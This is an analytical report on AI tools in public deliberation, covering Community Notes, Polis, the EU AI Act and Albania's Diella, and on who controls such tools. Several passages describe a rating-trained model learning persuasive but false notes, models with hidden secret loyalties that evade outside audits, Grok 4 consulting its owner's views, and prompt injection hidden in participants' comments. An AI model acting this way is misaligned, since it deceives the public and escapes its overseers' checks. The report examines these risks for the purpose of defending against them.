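Using several independent tools protects a group from the blind spots of any one tool, if the tools make different mistakes and people see what more than one has written. Community Notes only partly meets these conditions. Nineteen AI accounts were still active when Miller and colleagues did their study, but some belonged to the Community Writer, and that one system wrote more than half of all displayed notes. Its two drafting models are both versions of Grok and may well make the same mistakes. The system also limits how often both models can submit a note on the same post, because each extra note takes up raters' time.

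Publishing prompts and models protects people from secret instructions. Revel and Pénigaud want designers to make their choices explicit so that the public can assess them and, where relevant, consent to them. X publishes its rating algorithm and data so that anyone can audit them, and R Street Institute and Indicator both used the data for their counts. X's team has also released the Community Writer's code and prompts, but one of its two writing models has only a short prompt because developers trained it on what people had previously found helpful. People who read that prompt will learn little about what the model learned in training. R Street Institute points out that X had not disclosed who ran the AI accounts in its study, or which models they used.

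### The risks the designers named

Li and colleagues warned in 2025 that a tool trained to earn good ratings might learn to write notes that are persuasive but wrong. X's team has since trained a model on ratings, so the risk is now real. Ratings can't show whether the model has learned to do this, because people may rate a false note as helpful. The Community Writer's filters offer some protection, but at least one of them is also an AI model. When a post contains an image or video, that filter compares screenshots of the post with screenshots of the cited sources.

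They also worried that AI would discourage human writers. The R Street Institute found that people kept writing between 54,000 and 70,000 notes a month. Indicator reports that the number of people who wrote at least one note a month fell by 8.4% in 2025, but AI writers arrived only that September, so the fall probably has other causes too. In June 2026, no human had proposed a note on 42% of the posts that displayed one. Miller and colleagues infer that people were satisfied with the AI notes and saw no need to write their own. Some people may instead have stopped trying because the AI drafts a note within minutes, usually before they can.

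Li and colleagues also worried that if every AI writer aims for the same approval score, notes might converge on one bland, inoffensive style. They suggested rewarding tools for trying new approaches as well as for high scores. X's quotas reward only approval. They are based on a tool's hit rate, which is its displayed notes minus its rejected ones, divided by all its recent notes that have had a fair chance of a verdict. A tool with 30 displayed notes and 10 rejected ones out of 200 has a hit rate of 10% and may submit 50 notes a day. At 20%, it may submit 500.

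The quotas are meant to address the fourth risk, that AI would write more notes than people can rate. A note needs about ten ratings before X will display it. Suppose raters have time for 1,000 ratings, enough for 100 notes. If tools submit 200 notes and people spread their ratings evenly, each gets five and X can't display any of them. Quotas don't fully solve the problem. In June 2026, 54% of the notes still waiting for a verdict, AI and human notes combined, had fewer than ten ratings.

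### Whether people end up more capable

A process could follow all these rules and still leave people worse at making decisions together. *Deliberative Muscles & AI* (Chwalisz, McKinney and colleagues, 2026), the full version of DemocracyNext's paper, therefore asks whether participants, facilitators and institutions are more capable at the end than at the start. It lists seven abilities that deliberation should exercise: self-reflection, reasoning, dialogue, vulnerability, collaboration, imagination and facilitation.

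Taking a tool away shows whether it has strengthened people's ability or only substituted for it. People who train with an abacus, for example, can still do arithmetic without one. An operator could test members of a citizens' panel without AI before and after the process, and compare them with a panel that never used it. Chwalisz and colleagues leave such measurement to future work and mostly judge tools by reasoning about them. The most direct evidence they cite comes from outside deliberation. People who had AI help with mathematics and reading for ten minutes did worse once they lost it.

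They think participants lose almost nothing by leaving transcription, translation and scheduling to AI, because these tasks teach them little about deliberating. Having AI draft a summary takes away some useful work, but this may be worthwhile if people then question and revise the draft. They argue that leaving AI to make sense of the whole discussion defeats the purpose of the process. One practitioner they quote describes the result as a "layer of plastic wrap" between people and their own conclusions. On this view, Dembrane's practice is acceptable because participants keep working on the analysis, while the Habermas Machine hardly counts as deliberation. Dembrane's chief executive is one of the paper's four authors, so its favourable examples of that tool deserve some caution.

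The test gives the least guidance when a tool produces a better recommendation that people understand but could not have written themselves. Chwalisz and colleagues say there is no single answer. It probably depends on whether the group will need the ability again. A reader of X loses little if software writes the correction under a doctored photo, but an assembly that meets every year needs to remain able to draft its own proposals.

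Their test can also conflict with the principle of mutual respect proposed by Enríquez and colleagues, who want AI to flag offensive language and suggest other wording. DemocracyNext objects to software that softens harsh messages before they reach the other person, because people then lose practice in dealing with conflict. Both could accept a tool that suggests changes privately and lets the writer decide, since the writer would still be responsible for the words and the reader would get what the writer chose to send.

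### When the rules conflict

Most of the rules compete for participants' limited attention. Suppose each member of a 300-person panel has 15 minutes, a summary takes five minutes to read, and checking one line against its sources takes a minute. A member given one summary can read it and check ten lines. Reading three rival summaries would take the full 15 minutes. That would protect the panel from one tool's bias but leave members no time to catch errors that all three share.

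An operator could instead give each summary to a third of the panel. Each summary would then get up to 1,000 checks, and members could compare accounts when they met. However, they would start the discussion with different impressions of what the public had said. Software could also highlight where the summaries differ, but the panel would then depend on it to decide which differences matter.

Openness can conflict with independent judgement. If raters can see how others have voted, they may copy them, and the formula works only if people rate notes independently. Partly for this reason, X waits 48 hours before publishing its rating data. A council could similarly publish the prompt behind an AI summary from the start but withhold people's verdicts on the summary until everyone has voted.

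## Who controls the tool, and do limits on it stop them?

A rule that keeps an AI tool subordinate has to specify whom it is subordinate to. Participants rarely configure the tool. The operator picks the model and writes its instructions, and a perfectly obedient tool will slant a summary if the operator tells it to. A human facilitator might refuse, or tell a journalist. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) lists this difference among the reasons governments may come to prefer AI to human officials, since a system under firm control doesn't challenge authority out of personal conviction.

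Limits on a tool can protect participants from the tool without protecting them from the people who control it. How much the limits protect participants depends on who those people are and how they exert their influence.

### What operators choose

Some of the best evidence on operators comes from Polis, a platform where people vote on one another's short statements. *It Takes Three to Converse* (Gelauff, 2026) analysed 119 Polis conversations with 100 or more participants. Operators typically wrote about 23 statements before voting began, which made up 17.6% of the final set in the median conversation. Most of the rest came later, but operators also controlled which of those statements people saw. In 59 of the 115 conversations where the setting is known, new statements stayed hidden until the operator approved them. In the others, they appeared at once and the operator could remove them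 afterwards.

Polis doesn't show people whether the operator accepted or rejected their statement. Operators have good reasons to reject some statements, such as abusive or duplicate ones, but someone whose statement never appears can't tell whether it broke a rule or the operator just didn't want it.

Even the way an operator words a statement can affect how many people see it. Polis picks each person's next statement at random, but gives some statements more weight than others. If two statements have the same number of responses, the same number of passes and the same tendency to divide the groups, their relative weights depend only on

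((A + 1) / (S + 2))²

where A is the number of people who agreed and S is the total number of responses. Suppose ten people respond to a statement about a library, and all ten want to keep it. If the statement is "Keep the library open", everyone agrees and the expression equals (11/12)². If it is "Close the library", everyone disagrees and it equals (1/12)². The first version is 121 times as likely to be the next one shown, although both responses convey the same opinion. After 30 responses, the ratio is 961. The formula is the developer's choice, but the operator decides which way round to put the opening statements.

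Operators of LLM tools can also run the model many times and pick the answer they like. Revel and Pénigaud warn against using AI summaries of public opinion to justify political decisions after the fact. If each summary has a 10% chance of favouring a council's preferred plan, a council that generates 20 summaries has an 88% chance of getting at least one that does. It could publish only that one, along with the prompt, and participants who checked every line might find nothing false. The council could prevent this by committing to one model, one prompt and one run before any comments arrive. Giving the council the final say over the tool doesn't prevent it, because the council is the one misusing the tool.

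### What developers decide

A council that tries to be fair still depends on its developer's idea of fairness. A model will present both sides of a question if its developer trained it to treat the question as open, but only one if it was trained to treat the question as settled. Either answer looks neutral to people who share the developer's view. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* reports Palomo Hernández's argument that a system's training data, its goal and its way of combining opinions all contain assumptions about what deliberation should accomplish. A developer's assumptions have a wider effect than an operator's because they affect every council that uses the model, rather than a single consultation.

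A developer, or an intruder with access to the training process, could also give a model a hidden aim. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls a model secretly loyal if it advances a specific actor's interests without operators, auditors or users being told. The actor might be a foreign government or an executive at the company that built the model. Because the loyalty is hidden, customers and critics can't object to it as they could if the developer openly documented whose interests the model serves.

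Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argued in 2025 that an AI secretly loyal to an institution's leaders could help them carry out a coup. *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* (Lamerton and Roger, 2026) starts from this concern. An AI tool used in a consultation could have a much smaller hidden aim, such as making one company's plan look slightly more popular than it is.

In the nearest public example, in July 2025, users found that Grok 4, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, looked up Musk's stated views before answering some politically sensitive questions. According to *A research agenda for secret loyalties*, xAI said it had not intended this and attributed the behaviour to the model's knowledge of who had made it. If that is right, a model can come to favour one person's opinions without anyone planning it.

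*AI Integrity* (Banerjee and Aarne, 2026) argues that a general ideological slant is fairly easy to detect because standard tests already cover political topics. A narrow loyalty is harder to find. If it affects one conversation in 1,000, a tester who tries 500 random conversations has only a 39% chance of seeing it, and might not recognise it. When Lamerton and Roger planted a narrow loyalty in some models, tests from the outside mostly missed it, while checks of the training data found the planted examples. A council can run tests from the outside but usually has no access to the training data, so it depends on the developer for the more effective check.

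Defenders have one advantage because a secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular. *A research agenda for secret loyalties* suggests listing the likeliest beneficiaries and testing whether a model treats them differently from similar people or organisations. This is of limited help, because Lamerton and Roger's outside tests still missed the loyalty most of the time when the testers knew whom it favoured. The agenda also advises governments to buy from several suppliers and to get their testing tools from a different source than the systems they test.

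Limits on authority do less to solve this problem. Good monitoring might restrict a secretly loyal model to subtle, low-stakes actions, and that restriction would help a great deal if the model controlled weapons. But in a deliberation, slanting a summary slightly may be enough to sway the outcome.

### Participants and outsiders

Participants can also try to control a tool through what they submit. In prompt injection, for example, a participant hides a command in a comment, hoping the model will follow it instead of treating it as an opinion. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* tested such attacks on AI-written consensus statements, using data from a 2023 deliberation experiment in the UK. Ordinary models were widely vulnerable, especially when opinion was evenly split. In those cases, a small push also matters most, and participants have the least reason to suspect the result.

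Defences helped substantially. They included software that looks for hidden commands, further training, and a step that converts each opinion into a structured form before the model combines the opinions. The structured form leaves less room for a command, but it may omit some of a participant's reasons.

People can manipulate a tool just by misstating what they want. Suppose a tool asks five residents how much the council should spend on a playground, and their honest answers are £40,000, £45,000, £50,000, £55,000 and £60,000. Both the average and the middle answer are £50,000. If the last resident claims to want £100,000, the average rises to £58,000, but the middle answer doesn't change. An operator who reports the middle answer removes that resident's reason to exaggerate, whatever model the tool uses.

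Coordinated groups are harder to stop. *Rules Before Oracles* (2026) proposes selecting the arguments people see with rules that anyone can audit and users can adjust. It describes simulations in which up to a quarter of the participants work together, for instance by flooding the discussion with near-copies of one argument. The simulations assume that nobody can vote twice, so a real platform would also have to verify identities.

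It is hard to say how often people attempt any of this. Gelauff began with 271 Polis conversations and excluded only two over concerns about vote integrity. But those exclusions reflect only manipulation that left visible traces in the data, and real people who agree to vote the same way may leave none.

Restricting the council's own assistant would not stop outsiders from using a different one. *The AI Democracy Dilemma* (Altman, 2026) describes a fictional campaign in 2029 in which secretive backers pay for an AI system that identifies a public grievance, drafts a citizens' initiative to exploit it, organises signature collection and fills online forums with invented supporters. Experiments have already shown that chatbots can get more people to sign real petitions.

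### Losing control without a plot

Kulveit and colleagues argue that people could lose control of their institutions even if nobody tries to take it. In their view, institutions serve people partly because people deliberately steer them, for example by voting, and partly because institutions cannot work without people. States need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, so even autocrats have to keep a fair number of people on their side.

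If AI systems did most of this work, the second reason would weaken. Kulveit and colleagues compare the result to states funded by oil revenue, which depend less on their citizens and can more easily ignore them. The comparison is suggestive, but Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one.

They expect governments to adopt AI because it makes administration cheaper and faster, because it gives leaders more control over how officials behave, and because a government that insisted on human decisions would fall behind rival states. Elections would continue and politicians would still formally decide, but they would increasingly ask AI systems which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Oversight boards might need more AI to understand what they were overseeing.

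People might want to use the state to protect their place in the economy, but that gets harder over time. Companies that profit from AI can spend some of their money on influencing politics and culture, and the policies they win can make them more money.

This is a stronger claim than Aghion and Tirole's. Their principal checks an adviser less when checking isn't worth the effort, and can start again when it is. Kulveit and colleagues argue that an institution that keeps checking loses ground to rivals that don't. People also have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to replace, so fewer could take the work back.

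If that is right, limits on advisory tools would leave much of the problem unsolved. Even if every council in a country read the original comments and voted on every decision, residents might have little influence over a national government that no longer needed their taxes or cooperation. Kulveit and colleagues say that nobody has a concrete, plausible plan to prevent this, and that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough.

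Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account is too deterministic, because it treats technology as the main force and society as mostly giving way to it. Its feedback loops all make matters worse, and it largely leaves out conflict and organised resistance. Jedlička borrows a metaphor from Roland's *War and Technology*, in which technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it. People also react to what they expect AI to do, so the fear of losing power could cause a political upheaval long before AI systems have any power.

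The criticism is partly unfair, because Kulveit and colleagues do ask whether people would notice and organise. They answer that pressure from one part of society would undermine resistance in another. But neither they nor Jedlička shows whether resistance would succeed. Jedlička's more modest conclusion, that the future could branch or reverse in ways an account of smooth decline leaves out, is easier to accept.

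Camden council dropped Remesh's predicted votes and accepted the extra work of manual checks, which is a little evidence that institutions don't always give in. But the council wasn't competing with a borough that skipped the checks. The argument is more convincing for armies, tax authorities and economic ministries than for public consultations.

### Sponsors had this power before AI

Human-run assemblies also have gatekeepers, who pay for the assembly, frame the question and invite the experts. Revel and Pénigaud point out that in an ordinary opinion poll, people choose between answers the pollster wrote. A deliberative poll gives a representative sample of the public time to learn and discuss before they answer, but the organisers still fix the options in advance.

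Adding AI doesn't necessarily remove these gatekeepers. Lazar and Manuali describe an earlier project by Konya and colleagues in which the facilitation team wrote the discussion guide, selected which draft policies went forward and chose the experts who refined them. The public deliberated and voted on the policies at the end.

AI could still reduce the sponsor's control. LLMs can process free-form answers from thousands of people, which lets participants raise options that the sponsor left out. Something similar is possible without LLMs. In 2022, more than 5,000 people gave input to the members of Austria's national climate assembly through five Polis conversations that ran alongside it.

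Some evidence suggests that participants add statements with wider appeal than the operators' own. In the conversations Gelauff studied, people disagreed in 29.4% of their votes on operators' opening statements and 17.0% of their votes on other participants' statements. Part of the gap may come from the weighting formula, which favours statements people agree with. Operators may also be more willing than participants to write something unpopular.

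Sponsors also have power after an assembly ends, because they can ignore its recommendations. Weinberg (2026), in the Carnegie Endowment paper *Realizing the Potential Gains of AI-Enabled Deliberative Democracy*, suggests using AI to compare an assembly's recommendations with what the government later does. A public record of which proposals the government adopted or dropped would make it harder to drop them quietly.

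All of this depends on the sponsor not also controlling the AI. A sponsor who would pick friendly experts could just as easily pick a friendly model or limit an assistant to friendly documents. Critics would find that harder to notice than a biased list of invited speakers, which they can read to see who is missing.

### Restraining the people behind the tool

Four remedies are aimed at controllers instead of at the tool:

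| Remedy | Whose power it reduces most | What it leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| Public ownership | Private suppliers | The power of the government that owns the tool |
| Open software and models | Developers | The operator's choice of question, statements and moderation |
| Independent audit | Developers and operators | Hidden aims that tests miss |
| Separating sponsor from operator | Sponsors | The developer's choices |

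Weinberg wants governments and foundations to fund publicly governed, open-source platforms. A consultation run on a private company's software is vulnerable to the company changing the algorithm or discontinuing the product. Altman also recommends public-interest platforms, along with independent audits. But public ownership could put a government in charge of measuring opposition to its own plans, so the platform's managers would need protection from ministers.

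Openness does not always let outsiders reproduce a tool's results. Polis's code is public and its vote records are often available to download, but Gelauff could not reproduce the opinion groups it reported from the votes alone. The software builds each new result on the previous one, so the groups depend on earlier calculations as well as the final votes. When Gelauff recalculated 112 conversations from the final votes, the number of groups matched Polis's in 70 and differed in 42. Where they differed, neither number is necessarily right. The software is also designed to sort people into two to five groups, so it looks for at least two even when the public isn't divided.

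An error in Polis's code switched off the weighting of statements from March 2025 to July 2026, even though anyone could read the code. Openness allowed an outsider to document these problems, but it didn't prevent them. Openness helps even less with an LLM, because nobody can find a hidden loyalty by reading the billions of numbers that make up the model. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* notes that researchers have already put such loyalties into models that anyone can download. Publishing the training data as well would give auditors more to examine.

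Audits are most useful when they have a clear standard to apply. Weinberg proposes that a summarising tool should preserve dissenting and rare contributions about as well as human summarisers do, and that public bodies should not use a tool that fails. An auditor could test this by giving the same comments to the tool and to a team of people. Audits that look for secret changes to a model are much less developed, and Banerjee and Aarne doubt that market incentives alone will get the necessary research funded.

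Of the four remedies, separating the sponsor from the operator needs the least technical skill. It also does the most about the choice of question, which the others barely address. In Camden, the council's own data staff helped to analyse answers that were meant to guide the council. For more independence, the council could pay for a consultation while another body decided the wording of the question, the model and the prompt. This would work less well if the operator needed the council's goodwill to win its next contract, so a fixed term and a guaranteed budget would help.

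Weinberg thinks most public bodies are not ready to apply such remedies. A body with few technical staff writes a loose specification, and the supplier interprets it generously. The contract's accountability terms prove unenforceable, and the body waives its right to inspect the algorithm or makes poor use of it. Public pay and hiring rules make it hard to recruit people who could do better. There is also no international standard for deliberation tools, although there are monitoring norms for election technology. Weinberg recommends specialist units that audit a tool before its contract comes up for renewal, and a certification scheme that the OECD, for example, could help set up.

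Weinberg gives no figures on how many contracts go wrong in this way, so the claim is an expert's judgement. Camden's experience only partly supports it, because the council left out the predicted votes without needing audit powers. Any public body can refuse to use a result that its supplier can't explain, as long as it still has staff who can do the work another way.

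## Where do laws and public bodies draw the line?

Official rules mostly let an AI tool advise as much as people like, as long as a person makes the final decision. The European Union's AI Act is stricter for certain uses, because it also considers how much the tool influences that person. But those uses are mostly in courts, election campaigns and decisions about individuals, so the Act imposes few requirements on tools that support public deliberation.

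### High-risk uses in the EU

The AI Act bans some uses of AI and sets demanding requirements for a longer list of "high-risk" uses in eight areas, such as policing, education and employment. The eighth area, justice and democratic processes, has two entries, which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces. The first covers tools that help judges interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case, and tools used similarly in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. The second covers tools intended to influence the result of an election or referendum, or how people vote in one, but not tools whose output voters never see directly, such as software that schedules a campaign's rallies.

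Under the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a tool's classification depends on the purpose intended by its provider, the company that puts it on the market. Keeping a person in charge does not take a tool off the high-risk list, so a tool that drafts judgments is high-risk even if a judge reads every word.

Providers can claim an exemption for a tool that only does one of four things: performs a narrow procedural task, improves work that a person has already finished, compares finished decisions with past patterns, or prepares for an assessment. Such tools are exempt because they are thought not to materially influence the outcome. This is close to a test of actual authority, and the guidelines apply it quite strictly. Software that sorts visa documents into fixed folders can be exempt, but not if it ranks them or marks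 some as "useful". Software that shows an official the relevant law can also be exempt, but not if it recommends what to decide in a particular case. A tool on the list that profiles people, for instance by predicting their preferences, is always high-risk. The exemption is weakened by the fact that providers assess their own tools.

The exemptions are more generous to AI that is used after a person has reached a judgement. In the European Commission's page of examples, *Administration of justice and democratic processes*, a tool can be exempt if it compares a judge's finished draft with the case file and points out questions the judge missed, but not if it writes the first draft. The rules don't cover software that only transcribes a hearing, but they could if it also summarises the key arguments. The Commission therefore accepts that a summary can affect a court's decision.

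### Is a consultation tool covered?

Suppose a city in the EU copied Camden's consultation and had AI sort 2,235 answers into ten themes. A council is not a court, and the draft guidelines limit the second entry to European, national, regional and local elections and referendums. The tool would therefore not be high-risk unless it also did something else on the list, such as deciding who gets benefits. That would hold even if councillors adopted the themes without reading any of the answers.

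An AI mediator such as the Habermas Machine would usually not be on the high-risk list either. Tools for dispute resolution are high-risk only if the outcome has legal effects, and a voluntary agreement or a non-binding recommendation normally has none. The mediator could be high-risk if a dispute resolution body used it and the result bound even one of the parties.

Whether an AI tool used before a referendum is classed as high-risk depends on its purpose. A chatbot that campaigners build to win votes is high-risk, as is an AI app that recommends parties to voters, but a chatbot that gives neutral information about voting is not. The European Partnership for Democracy's *Guidelines on High Risk AI systems* (2026) points out that because this test depends on intention, a system that influences political opinions can fall outside it. A summariser that accidentally dropped one side's best argument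 would not be high-risk, though it might change more votes than an ineffective campaign chatbot.

A party-matching app that uses only a fixed scoring formula doesn't count as AI under the draft guidelines. This gives designers a legal reason to prefer simple algorithms, in addition to Grossi's democratic one.

Consultation tools have had to meet a disclosure rule since August 2026. According to European Commission guidelines (2026), anyone who publishes AI-written text to inform the public about matters of public interest, including local politics and public services, must label it. The publisher can leave off the label only if a knowledgeable person has reviewed the substance, including the facts, and somebody takes legal responsibility for publishing the text. A spelling check or a quick approval is not enough, and the exception lapses if AI makes substantive changes after the review.

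The reviewer would presumably have to compare a consultation summary with the answers to check its facts. That is manageable for 2,235 answers, but with 100,000 a council might well choose the label instead.

The rule applies only to published text. A closed group such as the 40-person assembly in Esch-sur-Alzette probably doesn't count as the public, so its end-of-day summaries would need no label, even though its members were the most likely to act on them.

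| Use in the EU | Main duty |
|---|---|
| A council publishes an AI summary of a consultation | Label it, unless someone reviews the substance and takes responsibility |
| Only councillors and staff see the summary | No label |
| An AI assistant answers residents' questions | Residents must know they are dealing with AI |
| A chatbot campaigns for one side in a local referendum | High-risk requirements from December 2027 |
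| An AI app recommends parties to voters | High-risk requirements from December 2027 |

Some of these answers could change because the guidelines on high-risk uses are a draft and, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes, only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

### The ban on manipulation

*Article 5* bans the use of AI systems that deploy subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques and distort people's behaviour by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The ban applies even if nobody intended the distortion, and whether or not the tool is on the high-risk list. The Bundesnetzagentur's *Prohibited practices*, guidance from the German regulator, stresses that several conditions must all be met. One is significant harm, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* explains. The ban has applied since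 February 2025. Breaching it can lead to fines of up to €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

An operator who told an assistant to lie to a citizens' panel would come closest to breaking this ban. Even then, a court would have to decide whether pushing a panel towards the wrong plan does significant harm. The ban is harder to apply to the biased autocomplete tool described earlier. Its users didn't notice its influence, but the experiments measured their opinions, and the ban concerns behaviour.

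The ban does not seem to cover most of the subtler ways to control a result. A summary that neglects minority views by accident is not purposefully deceptive. If a council generates 20 summaries and publishes the one it likes best, the council is deceiving people, but the software may have produced each summary without deception.

### Oversight and automation bias

The Act addresses overreliance mainly in the European Commission's *Article 14*, which requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to "remain aware" of automation bias, which the article mentions as a particular concern for systems that give people information or recommendations.

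These requirements are sensible, but people can be aware of a bias and still have it. The doctors in the Pakistani trial missed planted errors despite their training. Article 14 doesn't require anyone to measure how often overseers catch mistakes.

When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the EU AI Act requires at least two competent people to separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it. Some police and border control uses are exempt. The Act has no such requirement for tools that advise judges or voters.

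The high-risk requirements were due to apply in August 2026, but the EU postponed them that summer. European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses on the list and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The EU postponed the requirements partly because the technical standards were late. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and had published only one standard by October 2026.

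Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) warns companies not to expect another extension, because the new dates are fixed and don't depend on the standards. Systems already in use before the deadline generally come under the requirements only if their design changes significantly, but a separate rule covers systems that public authorities use.

### Advice to parliaments

The Inter-Parliamentary Union (IPU), an organisation of national parliaments, published guidelines in December 2024 on how parliaments should use AI in their own work. Their first principle, in the words of an IPU summary, is that AI should "augment, not replace" human decision-making. IPU (2024) advises parliaments to start with small pilot projects and choose uses with clear benefits and manageable risks. Some parliaments already have experience with AI. Brazil's Chamber of Deputies, for example, first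 worked with it in 2013.

The guidelines allow AI to support lawmaking but recommend human oversight and disclosure rules. Under a disclosure rule, Porto Alegre's councillors would have known that ChatGPT had written the bill they were considering, but they could still have passed it unchanged.

The IPU also sees a use for AI in analysing public opinion on proposed laws, as long as members keep dealing with constituents directly. Direct contact helps guard against a bad summary because it gives members information that the software didn't select, though the constituents who get in touch may not be typical either.

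*Albania makes history with AI cabinet member*, an analysis by the Canadian law firm McCarthy Tétrault, describes a plan to give 83 Albanian members of parliament an AI assistant each. The government expected to have the assistants working by the end of 2026. They would record sessions, brief members on what they missed and suggest responses during debates. Formally, the assistants would only advise, and each member would still choose what to say. But if the 83 members took their replies from assistants built on one system, parliament might hear fewer independent arguments than the number of speakers would suggest.

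### Diella's powers

In September 2025, Albanian Prime Minister Edi Rama introduced an AI tool, Diella, as a minister and said that decisions on public tenders had been "definitively removed from the hands of ministers" (MercoPress, 2025). The opposition called the appointment unconstitutional.

The legal documents gave Diella no such power. DW found that Diella was not in the 16-member cabinet that President Bajram Begaj approved on 15 September. The decree made Rama responsible for setting up and running the "virtual minister", which has no legal existence of its own. If Diella made a bad recommendation, Rama would have to answer for it.

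The decree put Diella under Prime Minister Rama, and people can hold a prime minister to account, which they can't do with software. But Rama had presented Diella as a way to take tenders away from politicians, and he is the most powerful politician in the country. Whether this arrangement reduces corruption depends on who can change the system's instructions and who can check its results.

Diella's public role since then has been largely ceremonial. It addressed parliament from a large screen, and DW suggests that people may have written its script. It has the face of the actress Anila Bisha, who said she had sometimes worried about what her digital double would say. In 2026 the use of her face and voice led to a lawsuit. The government now says that people will make the final decisions on tenders.

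A less famous Albanian tool may have more actual authority. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) mentions that the government uses AI to translate its legislation and align it with EU law, as it must to join the EU. Officials can correct the output, but they can easily miss a translation error in hundreds of pages of technical law.

Diella would not automatically come under the strictest rules if Albania joined the EU. Public procurement isn't one of the eight high-risk areas, so even a system that actually awarded tenders might not have to meet the human oversight requirements, although an app that helps one voter choose a party would have to meet them.

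### Britain's call for human control

On 30 November 2026, the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand* sets out four aims for an agreement. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it is going wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. AI should benefit the public.

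Burnham was mainly worried about AI that improves itself without human involvement. He cited a letter from Britain's AI Security Institute, which also warned that no reliable evidence shows current safety methods will be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. He hopes the G20 countries will sign a "Manchester Compact" at their November 2027 summit. The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants human control "at every level" of AI development.

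If countries applied the first aim to advisory tools, a council would need some way to notice a bad summary and stop using it. This would be difficult because omissions are hard to see. The other aims would mostly bind developers, but they could help councils indirectly, for example if independent experts found a model with a hidden loyalty.

The principle would not require a council to label AI text, read the original comments or let participants ratify the result. It would not limit a tool's capability, as long as people could control it. It also does not specify which people should be in control. Burnham said that elected governments should shape AI's future, but if a government used a tool to slant a consultation, the tool would still be under human control.

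### Changes that no rule catches

A tool can gain authority in practice without triggering any of these rules. If a council's staff gradually stop reading the comments behind an AI summary, the software, its stated purpose and the council's legal powers all stay the same. The provider's classification of the system would not change either, because it is based on the intended purpose and made before the system goes on the market. Residents would learn from a label that AI wrote the summary, but not that staff had stopped reading the comments.

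Records of how often officials overrule a tool would help, but they are hard to interpret. If a council accepts 100 recommendations out of 100, the tool may be excellent or nobody may be reading them. The council could find out which by planting a mistake and checking whether staff notice it.

The operator also keeps most of its power over the process. A city in the EU can choose the question, write the prompt and pick the voting rule without making its consultation tool high-risk. Companies have similar freedom in shareholder votes, because the election entry in the draft guidelines covers only public elections and referendums. An asset manager could let an AI platform such as Proxy IQ effectively decide thousands of votes, and the AI Act's rules on democratic processes would not apply.
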